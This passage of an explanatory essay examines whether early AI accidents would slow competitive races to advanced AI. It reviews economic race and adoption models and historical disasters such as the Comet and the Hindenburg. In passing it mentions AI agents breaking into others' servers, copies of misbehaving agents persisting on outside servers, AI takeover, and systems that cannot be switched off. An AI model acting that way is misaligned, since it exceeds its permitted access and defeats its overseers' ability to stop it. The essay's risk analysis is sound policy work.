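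For the damage to cancel in Tan's model, a failure must also hurt both rivals equally. That is a reasonable assumption about an AI takeover but a poor one about most smaller accidents. When a company's AI breaks into somebody's servers, for example, that company faces the lawsuits. Suppose a developer would suffer damage of 500 from its own failure but only 200 from its rival's. The difference of 300 does not cancel, and the preemption threshold rises from 125 to 200.

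### Making the leader pay or share

One of Tan's two remedies deliberately creates such a difference by requiring the developer to put money into escrow, or issue a catastrophe bond, before deploying. With an extra liability of 500 that falls only on the leader, the threshold rises from 125 to 250, the point at which the leader can expect to break even. With a liability of 1,000, it rises to 375, the point at which the two rivals together can expect to break even. Tan calls this the double liability rule, because the leader is liable for the damage to both sides.

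Tan acknowledges that no company could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people survive, and that smaller sums would still help. The contract he describes is stricter than his formula, in which the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. Under the contract, a developer that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the deposit whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that penalty is certain, a deposit of 100 would raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 250, the same level as a liability of 500 in the formula.

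Liability doesn't make second place any better, so a government that expects to lose its independence if it loses the race may decide that the deposit is worth paying. Tan's other remedy is therefore to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. If the damage would be 500, guaranteeing the follower a third of the prize raises the threshold to 375. If it would be 1,000, the follower needs 40%.

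Too much sharing can also cause delay. With an equal split, neither rival would ever invest in going first, because it could get the same reward by waiting for the other. Tan would rather risk this delay than set the share too low, since people can make up for a delay but not for a catastrophe.

Second place may already be worth more than Tan assumes. Rearranging his two thresholds shows that there is a suicide region only if D is greater than SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). Any damage is enough if the follower gets nothing, but if it gets 40%, the damage in the worked example must exceed 1,000. Tan assumes that the winner takes everything because he expects advanced AI to bring military and economic dominance. This is more plausible for two hostile states than for two companies selling chatbots, because the second-best chatbot can still earn a great deal.

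Tan claims only that an accident will not deter rivals if it leaves their payoffs unchanged. He accepts that a warning shot could slow the race if it were bad enough to make governments impose liability or sharing. People who hope for a warning shot mostly expect it to lead to new laws, so they disagree with Tan less about the race than about whether governments would act.

### Whether the other side is bound to race

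Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, starts with the decision whether to accelerate. Two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build advanced AI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. They have even chances of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

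Restraint is stable if neither country would gain by breaking it alone. That requires:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other doesn't. If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. If the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an accident then convinces both that the cost is really 30. Each can expect 60 if both hold back and only 50 if it accelerates alone, so neither has a reason to accelerate if the other holds back.

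Unlike in Tan's model, the size of the danger matters here. But racing is still stable too. Once one country has accelerated, both bear the cost c whatever the other does, so c cancels out of the other's decision, as D did. In the example, a country that slowed down alone would cut its expected payoff from 30 to 10. So an accident could keep a race from starting, but once a race had begun, the same accident would only make a truce possible, and the two countries would have to slow down together.

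Much therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. If they are right, a country that sees its rival's acceleration as inevitable has helped to cause it. A government that paused after an accident might then find its rival more willing to pause than Tan's model suggests, but it would have to risk pausing first to find out.

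Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which advanced AI might or might not arrive in any given round. Until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary AI, and if one cheats, the other can punish it by racing from then on. Restraint is easier to maintain when both expect many more rounds, provided they earn more in those rounds by keeping to a normal pace than by racing. A disappointing first attempt could therefore make restraint easier by making advanced AI look further away. An accident just before advanced AI arrived would not have this effect, because there would be little time left to punish cheating.

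The RAND model leaves out one effect that its creators think plausible. Fast development might cause minor accidents, and a public backlash might then slow AI development and reduce the advantage of being first. In the example above, if first place fell in value from 100 to 50, a country would gain only 7.5 by accelerating alone. Restraint would then be stable at the original cost of 10, even if nobody became more afraid of a catastrophe.

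### When the leader can slow down

Racing is always one of the stable outcomes in the RAND model, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe conditions in which it isn't. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

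What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to race:

- When the danger is low, both race, and they cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research.
- When it is moderate, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing regardless of circumstances is no longer stable. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because a period without risk is worth more than the ground it loses.

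In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the danger is moderate if a summary measure of the disaster rate lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, a leader that slows down until its racing rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing throughout. An accident that raised the firms' estimate to 1.1 would make slowing down alone more profitable than racing. In this model, then, a warning shot can lead firms to slow down without any new law, by showing them that the danger is greater than they thought.

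An early warning can lead to restraint, but the same warning might change nothing if it comes after the firms have gone far beyond what safety research can handle. At that point the leader keeps racing despite the danger, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

This model's result differs from Tan's mainly because holding back does some good here. The risk depends on the most advanced AI in existence, so a leader that pauses reduces it, at least until the other firm catches up. In Tan's model, the follower can't reduce the risk at all, because the other side will deploy anyway. Real developers seem to be in between. One with a long lead could give everyone more time, but recent leads in language models have typically lasted weeks, and a developer that is level with its rival can't reduce the risk if it pauses alone.

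### What rivals know about each other

A truce requires each side to notice when the other breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide new models for a time. A cheating firm can then build a lead before its rival responds, so when the danger is moderate, the truce may hold only if the delay is short enough. This concern is realistic because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them.

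The earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, for instance because it has broken up its research teams. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to be first. Similarly, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

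If each firm knows at once when the other has stopped, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If the news travels very slowly, there are stable outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In a simplified version of the model, every stable outcome ends in disaster if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. An accident could increase that suspicion. If a company carries on after a frightening failure, its competitors learn something about the danger, but they also learn that the company may never stop.

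Tan expects that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, because a leader that saw its rival was years away from deployment could take more time over safety. Near the end, monitoring could have the reverse effect, because a country that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unfinished AI in self-defence. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with sharing the prize. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) also studied how uncertainty about rivals' abilities affects what developers invest in safety. Abraham and colleagues cite their paper among studies of how to promote cooperation.

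*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) shows most clearly the danger from developers who have fallen behind. In its model, two players gradually learn about a technology, and the one who knows less may overtake the other. In each period they can wait and learn more, or use the technology at once. If they use it, they can choose the most capable version they know how to build or a weaker one they understand better. Choosing the more capable version improves a player's chance of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the other player too.

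A developer that is behind can gamble on a system it understands less well. Suppose an accident forces the leading developer to spend a year repairing its systems. It returns to the race in second place, with less time and perhaps less money, and the version it understands best may no longer be good enough to win. The developer has learned to be careful, but caution now puts it at greater risk of losing the race.

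### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

These models mostly show the direction of an effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate its size. In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety work and research into more capable AI. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months when they follow a common rule, chosen to suit their joint interests, on how much computing power goes to research.

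The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common rule. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. He also reports results for 25%.

The companies in Gan's model hurry mainly because each wants to win the prize and because each ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe disappears. The contest's share of the gap depends on which of the two causes he removes first, and averaged over both orders it is 65%. When the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, that average is 44%.

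This supports Tan's view that the prize is the main thing to change, but Gan's assumptions partly produce the result. He assumes how fast the companies race, then sets how much they care about winning to match that speed. However, each company takes account of its own share of the added risk, so the size of the disaster still has some effect.

The safety rules that governments adopt after an accident might do little to slow companies down. In Gan's model, forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, which is still far above the level under the common rule. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains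 as much as before by going faster.

The researchers disagree about what happens if one company slows down by itself. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to an article about the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, a firm that credibly commits to slowing down should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan also finds that rivals slow down when one company adopts the coordinated pace, but only part of the way, and he warns that their response depends on how the prize works. A company that paused after an accident could therefore hope that its rivals would slow down somewhat, but it would be unwise to count on much.

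Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Tan that firms may race even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. This happens when the market is above a certain size. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. They also find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed and the risk rises.

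If an accident bankrupted one developer and the survivors bought its chips, fewer firms would hold the same equipment, and in this model they would put more of it into safety. The next attempt could then come later and be safer, even if nobody had learned anything about alignment. This would not happen if the bankrupt company's staff founded several new companies.

### Deployments that developers can undo

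In Tan's model, the game ends when somebody deploys. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms over two periods. A firm can deploy immediately or spend the first period on tests that give an imperfect indication of whether its AI is safe. If it deploys, everybody finds out whether the AI is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more harm. Because the firms use similar technology, each can also learn something about its own product from the other's failure.

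Competition can cause two opposite mistakes. The firms may deploy too early, because whoever is first keeps a larger share of the market. Or each may wait for the other to run the experiment, even when the two would earn more in total if both deployed at once. As the probability that the AI is unsafe rises, the firms move from the first mistake to the second. When that probability is high enough, neither deploys early, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

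An accident that makes AI look less safe would therefore slow these firms down, even without a treaty or a change in the prize. Similar technology makes each firm's experience more useful to the other, but it also makes a premature race more likely. If one firm's AI is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful competitor with a head start. Sometimes the firms rush only because each expects the other to, and a public accident might then change both expectations at once.

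The contained accidents of 2026 seem to fit this model better than Tan's, because developers could stop the AI agents responsible and keep competing. Tan's model, in which deployment happens once and cannot be reversed, better describes the first critical try. Firms that had learned to deploy a system, watch it and withdraw it if necessary would have good reason to trust that approach, but it would fail the first time they could not switch a system off.

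## Models of learning from failure and of commitment to one technology

In most of the race models, an accident matters because it changes how dangerous the rivals think AI is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of that change.

Suppose that one in five approaches to building advanced AI is dangerous. A dangerous approach has a 50% chance of causing an accident in a given year, and a sound one has a 10% chance. Out of 100 approaches, ten of the 20 dangerous ones and eight of the 80 sound ones have an accident in the first year. Ten of the 18 approaches that have accidents are therefore dangerous, so anyone who sees an approach cause an accident should raise the probability that it is dangerous from 0.2 to 0.56. A second accident a year later would raise it to 0.86. A first year without an accident would have lowered it from 0.2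 to 0.12.

The same accident can also reassure observers who expected something to go wrong sooner or later, because they learn that the safeguards contained it. If safeguards contain 50% of accidents when the approach is dangerous and 60% when it is sound, these observers should lower their probability that the approach is dangerous from 0.2 to 0.17.

They are right only if sound approaches have accidents as often as dangerous ones. If accidents are five times as common with dangerous approaches, as in the first calculation, someone who considers both the accident and its containment arrives at 0.51. So the two groups disagree about how often a sound approach goes wrong, and nobody has the records to settle that for a new technology. This is one way to understand Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation.

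### Stopping after bad news

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) models several firms that learn about a technology from each other's failures. Each firm can use a familiar machine with a known cost or a new one of unknown reliability. The new machines are either all good or all bad, and every firm sees the others' results. In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down, so after a single breakdown anywhere, every firm returns permanently to the familiar machine.

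In their real example, Boeing's competitor Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 because people suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

Before any breakdown, however, firms are bolder together than alone. In one numerical example, the familiar machine costs 2 per period, each breakdown costs 8, and a bad machine breaks down once per period on average. The firms also care much less about the future than about the present. Keller and Rady's formulas then give the highest probability of a bad machine at which it is still worth trying the new one:

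- 0.25 for a firm that ignores the future, because the expected cost of breakdowns is then exactly 2.
- 0.40 for a single firm that looks ahead, because it can keep a good machine and get rid of a bad one.
- 0.50 for two firms that cooperate, because they learn twice as fast.
- About 0.46 for two firms that decide separately, because each would like the other to do some of the testing.

No firm in this model gains by finishing first. They take more risk only because each period without a breakdown makes the other firms more willing to use the machine, and the experience those firms gain is useful to everyone. Because the firms see each other's results, one firm's failure can end the attempt for all of them, whereas in a race it might encourage the others to hurry.

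If good machines also break down occasionally, firms revise their estimates as in the opening example and may carry on after the first breakdown. They can also give up a good machine by mistake. Of the 18 approaches that had an accident in the opening example, eight were sound. If people abandoned all 18, they would never learn that those eight were sound, because an approach that nobody uses produces no further evidence. They would also keep using the ten dangerous approaches that had not yet had an accident. In the model, abandoning a sound approach is permanent, but real researchers could keep studying it in the laboratory and find a reason to try it again.

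### A bad approach or a hard problem

A disappointment is harder to interpret than an accident, because when years of work produce nothing, the approach may be wrong, or it may be right but need more time. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies how to search for a solution when you can't tell which. He mentions AI researchers who don't know which design would produce general intelligence or how large the system would have to be.

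Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being workable, and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A workable approach takes an average of one year to succeed if the problem is easy and ten years if it is hard. After three years without success, someone who knew the problem was easy would give the approach a 5% chance of being workable, while someone who didn't know whether it was easy or hard would give it 28%.

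Suppose researchers then switch to a second approach, and it also fails for three years. The problem now looks harder, so the first failure is weaker evidence against the first approach, and its chance of being workable rises to 32%. The best strategy in Wu's model therefore alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones. If the researcher knows the difficulty from the start, they never return to an abandoned approach.

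A disappointing first attempt at advanced AI could lead people to try another design for some years and then, if that also disappointed them, return to the original. The researcher in Wu's model searches as well as possible, though, while a real field may have lost the people and money it would need to go back.

### Three views on how fast to adopt

After an accident, a government also has to decide how widely to allow the next system, and economists have given conflicting advice on this.

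*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) models a planner who chooses how much of the economy uses AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use. If it turns out to be harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner can discover the harm only through use. If a quarter of the economy uses a harmful AI in the first period, the planner has a 25% chance of discovering the harm before the second.

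If the planner can withdraw the AI, the best choice is all or nothing. Full use in the first period has an expected value of b − μd, where μ is the probability that the AI is harmful. It also reveals whether the AI is harmful, so the planner continues only if it isn't. That adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight given to the second period. Full adoption is worthwhile if the total is positive, which requires:

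μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 version of the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a δ of 0.9, the limit is 0.39. If use taught the planner nothing, the limit would be 0.25. Between those two values, the AI is probably harmless, but the possible damage is large enough that the planner should expect a loss on average in the first period. The planner should adopt it anyway, because the information is worth more than the expected loss.

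The advice changes if nobody can stop using the AI after adopting it. In the same example, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.2 should adopt the AI in only about 69% of the economy at first. At 0.26, a planner who couldn't learn from use would not adopt it at all, but a planner who could learn would adopt it in about 47% of the economy, partly to find out whether it is harmful. At 0.56, the probability after the accident in the opening example, the planner should not use the AI in either case.

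Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) are much more cautious in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, evidence about a possible disaster arrives over time whether or not anybody uses the technology, so using it sooner doesn't speed up learning. If a disaster occurs, each sector that uses the technology may be unable to switch back to the old one.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% probability that the new technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. After 40 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 3%. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth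 is faster because the possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities.

These durations depend on rough inputs. The 20%, for instance, is double the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk. The model also assumes that the damage in each sector would exceed the benefit, so people would always switch back if they could.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) add a disagreement between the developer and the regulator. The developer thinks its AI is safer than the regulator does, and the regulator can't observe exactly what the developer believes. Having to pay for an accident won't much deter a developer that considers one very unlikely, so under liability after the fact it releases too much. Tan's double liability rule has the same problem, but his contract avoids it by making the penalty for uncertified deployment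 certain.

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise the developer may release the AI only to a limited number of users.
2. The regulator uses the results of this trial to approve general release or order the developer to withdraw the AI.

In one version of Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, a trial with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee useful information still has a 50% chance of producing it. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing a small trial.

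| Model | How people learn about the danger | If they can withdraw the technology | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans | By using it widely | Adopt it fully unless harm is too likely | Adopt it in part of the economy, or not at all if harm is too likely |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Adopt it as soon as it is more productive | Adopt it gradually, over decades |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a limited trial | If it looks risky, run a trial, then release or withdraw it | Allow or forbid it, without a trial |

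Much of Gans's conflict with Acemoglu and Lensman comes from the last two columns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the expected loss from a disaster is multiplied by the chance that a sector can't switch back. If that chance is zero, the expected loss is zero and there is no reason to wait. In Gans's model, an optimistic planner who can't reverse adoption becomes cautious, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Guerreiro and colleagues' trial is valuable because somebody can act on the results. They treat irreversible release as a single decision with no second stage. This is stricter than Gans's version, where people who can't get rid of a harmful AI can still keep it from spreading further.

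The rest of the conflict is about where the evidence comes from. Laboratory tests can reveal a fault in a model, but they are less likely to show how millions of people will change their behaviour once they have access to it. Gans is mainly concerned with harms of that kind, such as misinformation and lost jobs. His argument for learning by use doesn't apply to the first critical try, because people would discover the harm when nobody could withdraw the AI.

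An accident also gives evidence of how reversible such accidents are. If a developer shuts down its misbehaving agents within hours, a limited second attempt looks safer. If copies of the agents are still turning up on other people's servers months later, all three models imply more caution, even if the estimated probability of such an accident has not changed.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

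People may conclude that a design is dangerous and still find it hard to abandon. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on early events even after the original causes have gone. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled customers choosing between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. A technology can improve this way because engineers learn from experience or because users benefit from having the same thing. For example, a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it (*Path Dependence*, an article in an encyclopedia of economic history).

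In a small example of the model, eight customers arrive one at a time to buy design A or design B. Four prefer A and four prefer B, and each customer's preferred design is worth an extra 2.5 to them. Each sale of a design also makes it worth 1 more to every later customer. Once either design is three sales ahead, its lead outweighs the preference of 2.5, and every later customer buys it.

Suppose eight customers arrive in the order A, A, B, A, A, B, B, B, where each letter is the design that customer naturally prefers. After five sales, A leads by four to one. The last three customers would have preferred B, but they buy A, which finishes with seven sales to B's one. If the same customers arrive in the reverse order, B makes the first three sales and then all the rest. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, one design eventually wins every new customer even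 when customers of both types arrive at random.

Now suppose design A has an accident after its seven sales that lowers its value to everyone by an amount c. A is still six sales ahead. If c is less than 3.5 (6 − 2.5), all new customers still buy A, even those who prefer B. If c is between 3.5 and 8.5 (6 + 2.5), new customers buy whichever design they prefer, so either could still win the market. If c is greater than 8.5, all new customers buy B, and B takes the market.

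A can still be ahead after the contest reopens. If c is 4, A keeps an effective lead of two, and with customers arriving at random it has a five in six chance of locking in the market again. Each extra sale before the accident raises both limits by 1. If A had been 20 sales ahead, an accident with a c of 4 would not have mattered. The accident also has to damage A's reputation more than B's. If it frightens customers away from both equally, sales may collapse, but A keeps its advantage among those who still want to buy.

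Cowan (1990) used Arthur's ideas in *Nuclear Power Reactors* to explain why most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The United States Navy developed this design early and intensively for submarines. Light water therefore had a large head start when electricity companies began to want reactors, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

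In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate over light-water ones, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make one gas-cooled design the world standard. Their last sale was to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design, according to a book quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, the only surviving competitor to light water was a Canadian heavy-water design.

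Cowan reports that light water reactors were considered inferior to other designs. This is hard to prove because the other designs never had as much investment, so nobody knows how good they would have become. According to *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, dependence on light water also kept engineers from developing a safer kind of reactor, even after severe accidents.

Arthur warned that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to move an economy off such a path. Expectations can make the change even harder, since people avoid a design they expect everybody else to abandon. For this reason alone, an AI company with a promising new design could have trouble hiring engineers or raising money, even after an accident had discredited the usual design.

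### When a developer changes its design

A developer that has had an accident can repair its existing design or build a new one. Let q_old and q_new be the probabilities that each would be safe. V is the value of a safe system, and D is what the developer would have to pay if the system caused harm. Repairing the old design costs R and developing the new one costs K. The developer does better with the new design if:

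(q_new − q_old)(V + D) > K − R

Money already spent on the old design isn't in the formula, because the developer can't get it back either way. Past investment matters only because it usually makes repair much cheaper than starting again.

Suppose that a safe system is worth 100, a repair costs 10 and a new design costs 50. Switching is worthwhile only if the new design's expected value, before costs, exceeds the old one's by more than 40, the difference in cost. With the probabilities from the opening example, both designs start with a 0.8 chance of being safe, and one accident lowers the old design's chance to 0.44. The new design's advantage is then about 36, so the developer repairs the old one. After a second accident the advantage rises to about 66, and the developer switches.

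Changing the numbers shows what else could free a developer from its first design:

- **Liability:** If the developer would have to pay 20 for any harm, the advantage after the first accident rises from 36 to about 43, and it switches at once.
- **Destruction:** If the accident also wrecked equipment, so that a repair would cost 30, the new design would need an advantage of only 20.
- **A different kind of design:** The switch makes sense only if the accident doesn't cast doubt on the new design too. If the new design's chance of being safe also fell, to 0.6, its advantage would be only about 16.

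The third condition may be difficult to meet in AI, since the leading developers use similar methods. Competition adds to the difficulty, because K includes any customers the developer loses to a rival while it builds a new system. But a data centre can train many kinds of AI, so the huge sums spent on chips and buildings don't necessarily tie a developer to its current design. Staff who know only that design, and the software they have written for it, could tie the developer to it more strongly.

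Gans worries that by the time serious harm appears, the usual design may be so far ahead that switching is difficult or impossible. He suggests that governments pay for research into alternatives beforehand, even if hardly anyone uses them yet. In the example above, such research would only have to cut the cost of a new design from 50 to 45 for the developer to switch after the first accident.

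## What happened to other technologies after early disasters

The developer in the last example knows what a repair costs and how likely each design is to be safe. People who have restarted a failed technology seldom knew either. The seven cases below ended very differently from one another. The United States put a satellite into orbit eight weeks after its first satellite launcher exploded, while large passenger airships never returned to service.

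### The Atlantic telegraph cable

In August 1858, after several broken cables and a storm that nearly capsized the ships, an Anglo-American company connected Ireland and Newfoundland by telegraph. New York celebrated with a hundred-gun salute and fireworks. But the cable worked so poorly that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to transmit, and in September it stopped working entirely.

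In 1855 the physicist William Thomson calculated that the blurring of signals would grow with the square of a cable's length, so a cable six times as long would be 36 times as slow unless it was also thicker. Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon turned electrical experimenter, reported measurements that seemed to refute this. As Hunt (1996) explains in *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse*, the promoters welcomed his results. They made him their electrician and ordered a thin cable. When it worked badly, he applied up to 2,000 volts to it and damaged the insulation.

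A year later a cable through the Red Sea, backed by the British government, also failed. Taxpayers had to pay £36,000 a year for a line that never carried a complete message from end to end. By April 1861 companies had laid more than 11,000 miles of submarine cable, but only about 3,000 miles still worked. Hunt writes that many people saw telegraphy across oceans as "a great failed technology".

The Atlantic cable's backers had to persuade investors that the task was possible and that somebody had merely done it badly. They blamed Whitehouse, the company's electrician, as much as they could, according to *Redeeming Failure* (2020), a chapter from Hunt's later book on the subject. He deserved much of the blame, but the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications mentions recent research that found several causes outside his control. In places, for instance, the copper wire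 was so far off centre that it could break through its insulation. Blaming one person suited the company because it could hire another electrician but couldn't shorten the distance the cable had to cross.

The government and the company each appointed four members to a committee of inquiry, which heard evidence from 1859 to 1861. It concluded that proper research beforehand could have prevented the failures, and that a well-made cable, tested under water throughout its manufacture, should last for years. PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry* describes the inquiry as a model for later investigations, such as those into the loss of the Titanic and the space shuttle Challenger. The report also led cable companies to use standard materials and precise electrical measurement in place of each electrician's private methods.

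Cyrus Field, the American who had led the 1858 cable project, couldn't raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. The Engineer attributes the six-year wait to disappointment, though the American Civil War, which began in 1861, probably contributed. The new cable contained nearly three times as much copper. It snapped in 1865, more than 1,000 nautical miles out. In 1866 the same ship laid another one successfully, then recovered the broken cable and completed that too. The 1866 line could carry eight words a minute, 80 times as many as the 1858 line.

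While the Atlantic cable had a poor reputation, the American company Western Union spent $3 million on a land route through Alaska and Siberia, with only a short underwater crossing at the Bering Strait. It gave up in 1867 because the Atlantic cable laid in 1866 was working. If that cable had snapped too, telegrams from New York to London might have gone through Siberia.

### The Vanguard rocket

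On 6 December 1957 the United States tried to launch its first satellite on a Navy rocket called Vanguard. The rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras. The Soviet Union had already put two satellites into orbit that autumn, and newspapers called the American one "Flopnik".

Nobody was hurt in the Vanguard failure, and the engineers never fully agreed on the cause. The company that built the rocket suspected low pressure in a fuel tank, while the company that built the engine suspected a loose fuel connection. The Vanguard team raised the tank pressure and carried on. A second rocket went out of control 57 seconds after launch on 5 February 1958. A third, on 17 March, carried a small satellite into orbit, where it remains. Only three of Vanguard's 11 launches succeeded.

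By March, however, the United States already had a satellite. The Army had launched Explorer 1 on 31 January with a rocket from Wernher von Braun's team, which had lost the job to Vanguard in 1955 but still wanted it. Sputnik, rather than the explosion, was the reason for the hurry. The defence secretary had told the Army in early November to prepare a launch, a month before Vanguard blew up. Even without von Braun's team, the United States would have had a satellite in orbit within 15 weeks of the explosion.

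### The de Havilland Comet

The world's first jet airliner, the British-made de Havilland Comet, was in service by May 1952. A year later one broke up in a squall near Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard. In January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights, and engineers made dozens of changes to deal with everything they thought might have gone wrong. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

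After that, the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly, and investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water. They repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights, and the cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000. The cause was metal fatigue. Tiny cracks had grown from the edges of openings in the cabin, where the stress was far higher than the designers had calculated.

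De Havilland strengthened the cabin and brought out a larger Comet, which entered service in October 1958, four and a half years after the last crash. By then the Soviet airline Aeroflot had been flying passengers in jets for two years. Three weeks after the new Comet's first Atlantic service, Pan American began flying across the Atlantic with the Boeing 707, which could carry about twice as many people. Boeing eventually built more than 800 707s, compared with 114 Comets of all types. A competitor bought de Havilland in 1960.

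Jet travel therefore went ahead, with Boeing as the new leader. The accidents probably helped Boeing, which could also use what the British investigators had learned, as firms learn from rivals' failures in Choi and colleagues' model. But Boeing had started building its prototype in 1952, before any Comet passenger had died, and its larger aircraft might well have taken the lead anyway.

### The Hindenburg

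Large airships once looked like the future of long-distance travel, as Briefly's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* notes. The biggest was the German airship Hindenburg, which was more than 800 feet long. On 6 May 1937 it caught fire while landing in New Jersey. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire, which killed 36 people.

Investigators never proved what ignited the Hindenburg's hydrogen, though a spark of static electricity is the usual explanation. Engineers could prevent another such fire without knowing the cause by using helium, which also lifts an airship but doesn't burn. But the United States controlled nearly all of the world's helium, and in 1938 its interior secretary refused to let Nazi Germany have any. So the Zeppelin company used hydrogen again when it flew a sister ship in September 1938, 16 months after the fire. The sister ship never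 carried paying passengers, and in 1940 the German government had it scrapped for its metal.

Britain had already abandoned its airships after one crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. In 1933 the US Navy's helium-filled Akron crashed in a storm, killing 73. Aeroplanes were also improving quickly. Pan American was carrying passengers across the Pacific by the end of 1936 and across the Atlantic by the summer of 1939, in about half the time an airship took. Even with enough helium, the Zeppelin company would soon have struggled to sell tickets.

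### Nuclear power after three accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and there were no confirmed deaths. American companies ordered no new reactors for almost 30 years afterward, so the accident can look like the end of the industry.

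Orders for new reactors in the United States had already collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which made the decline worse and harder to reverse. American electricity companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and reactors kept getting more expensive. The companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. They finished dozens of older projects, many of them after the accident, under stricter rules on training and control-room design.

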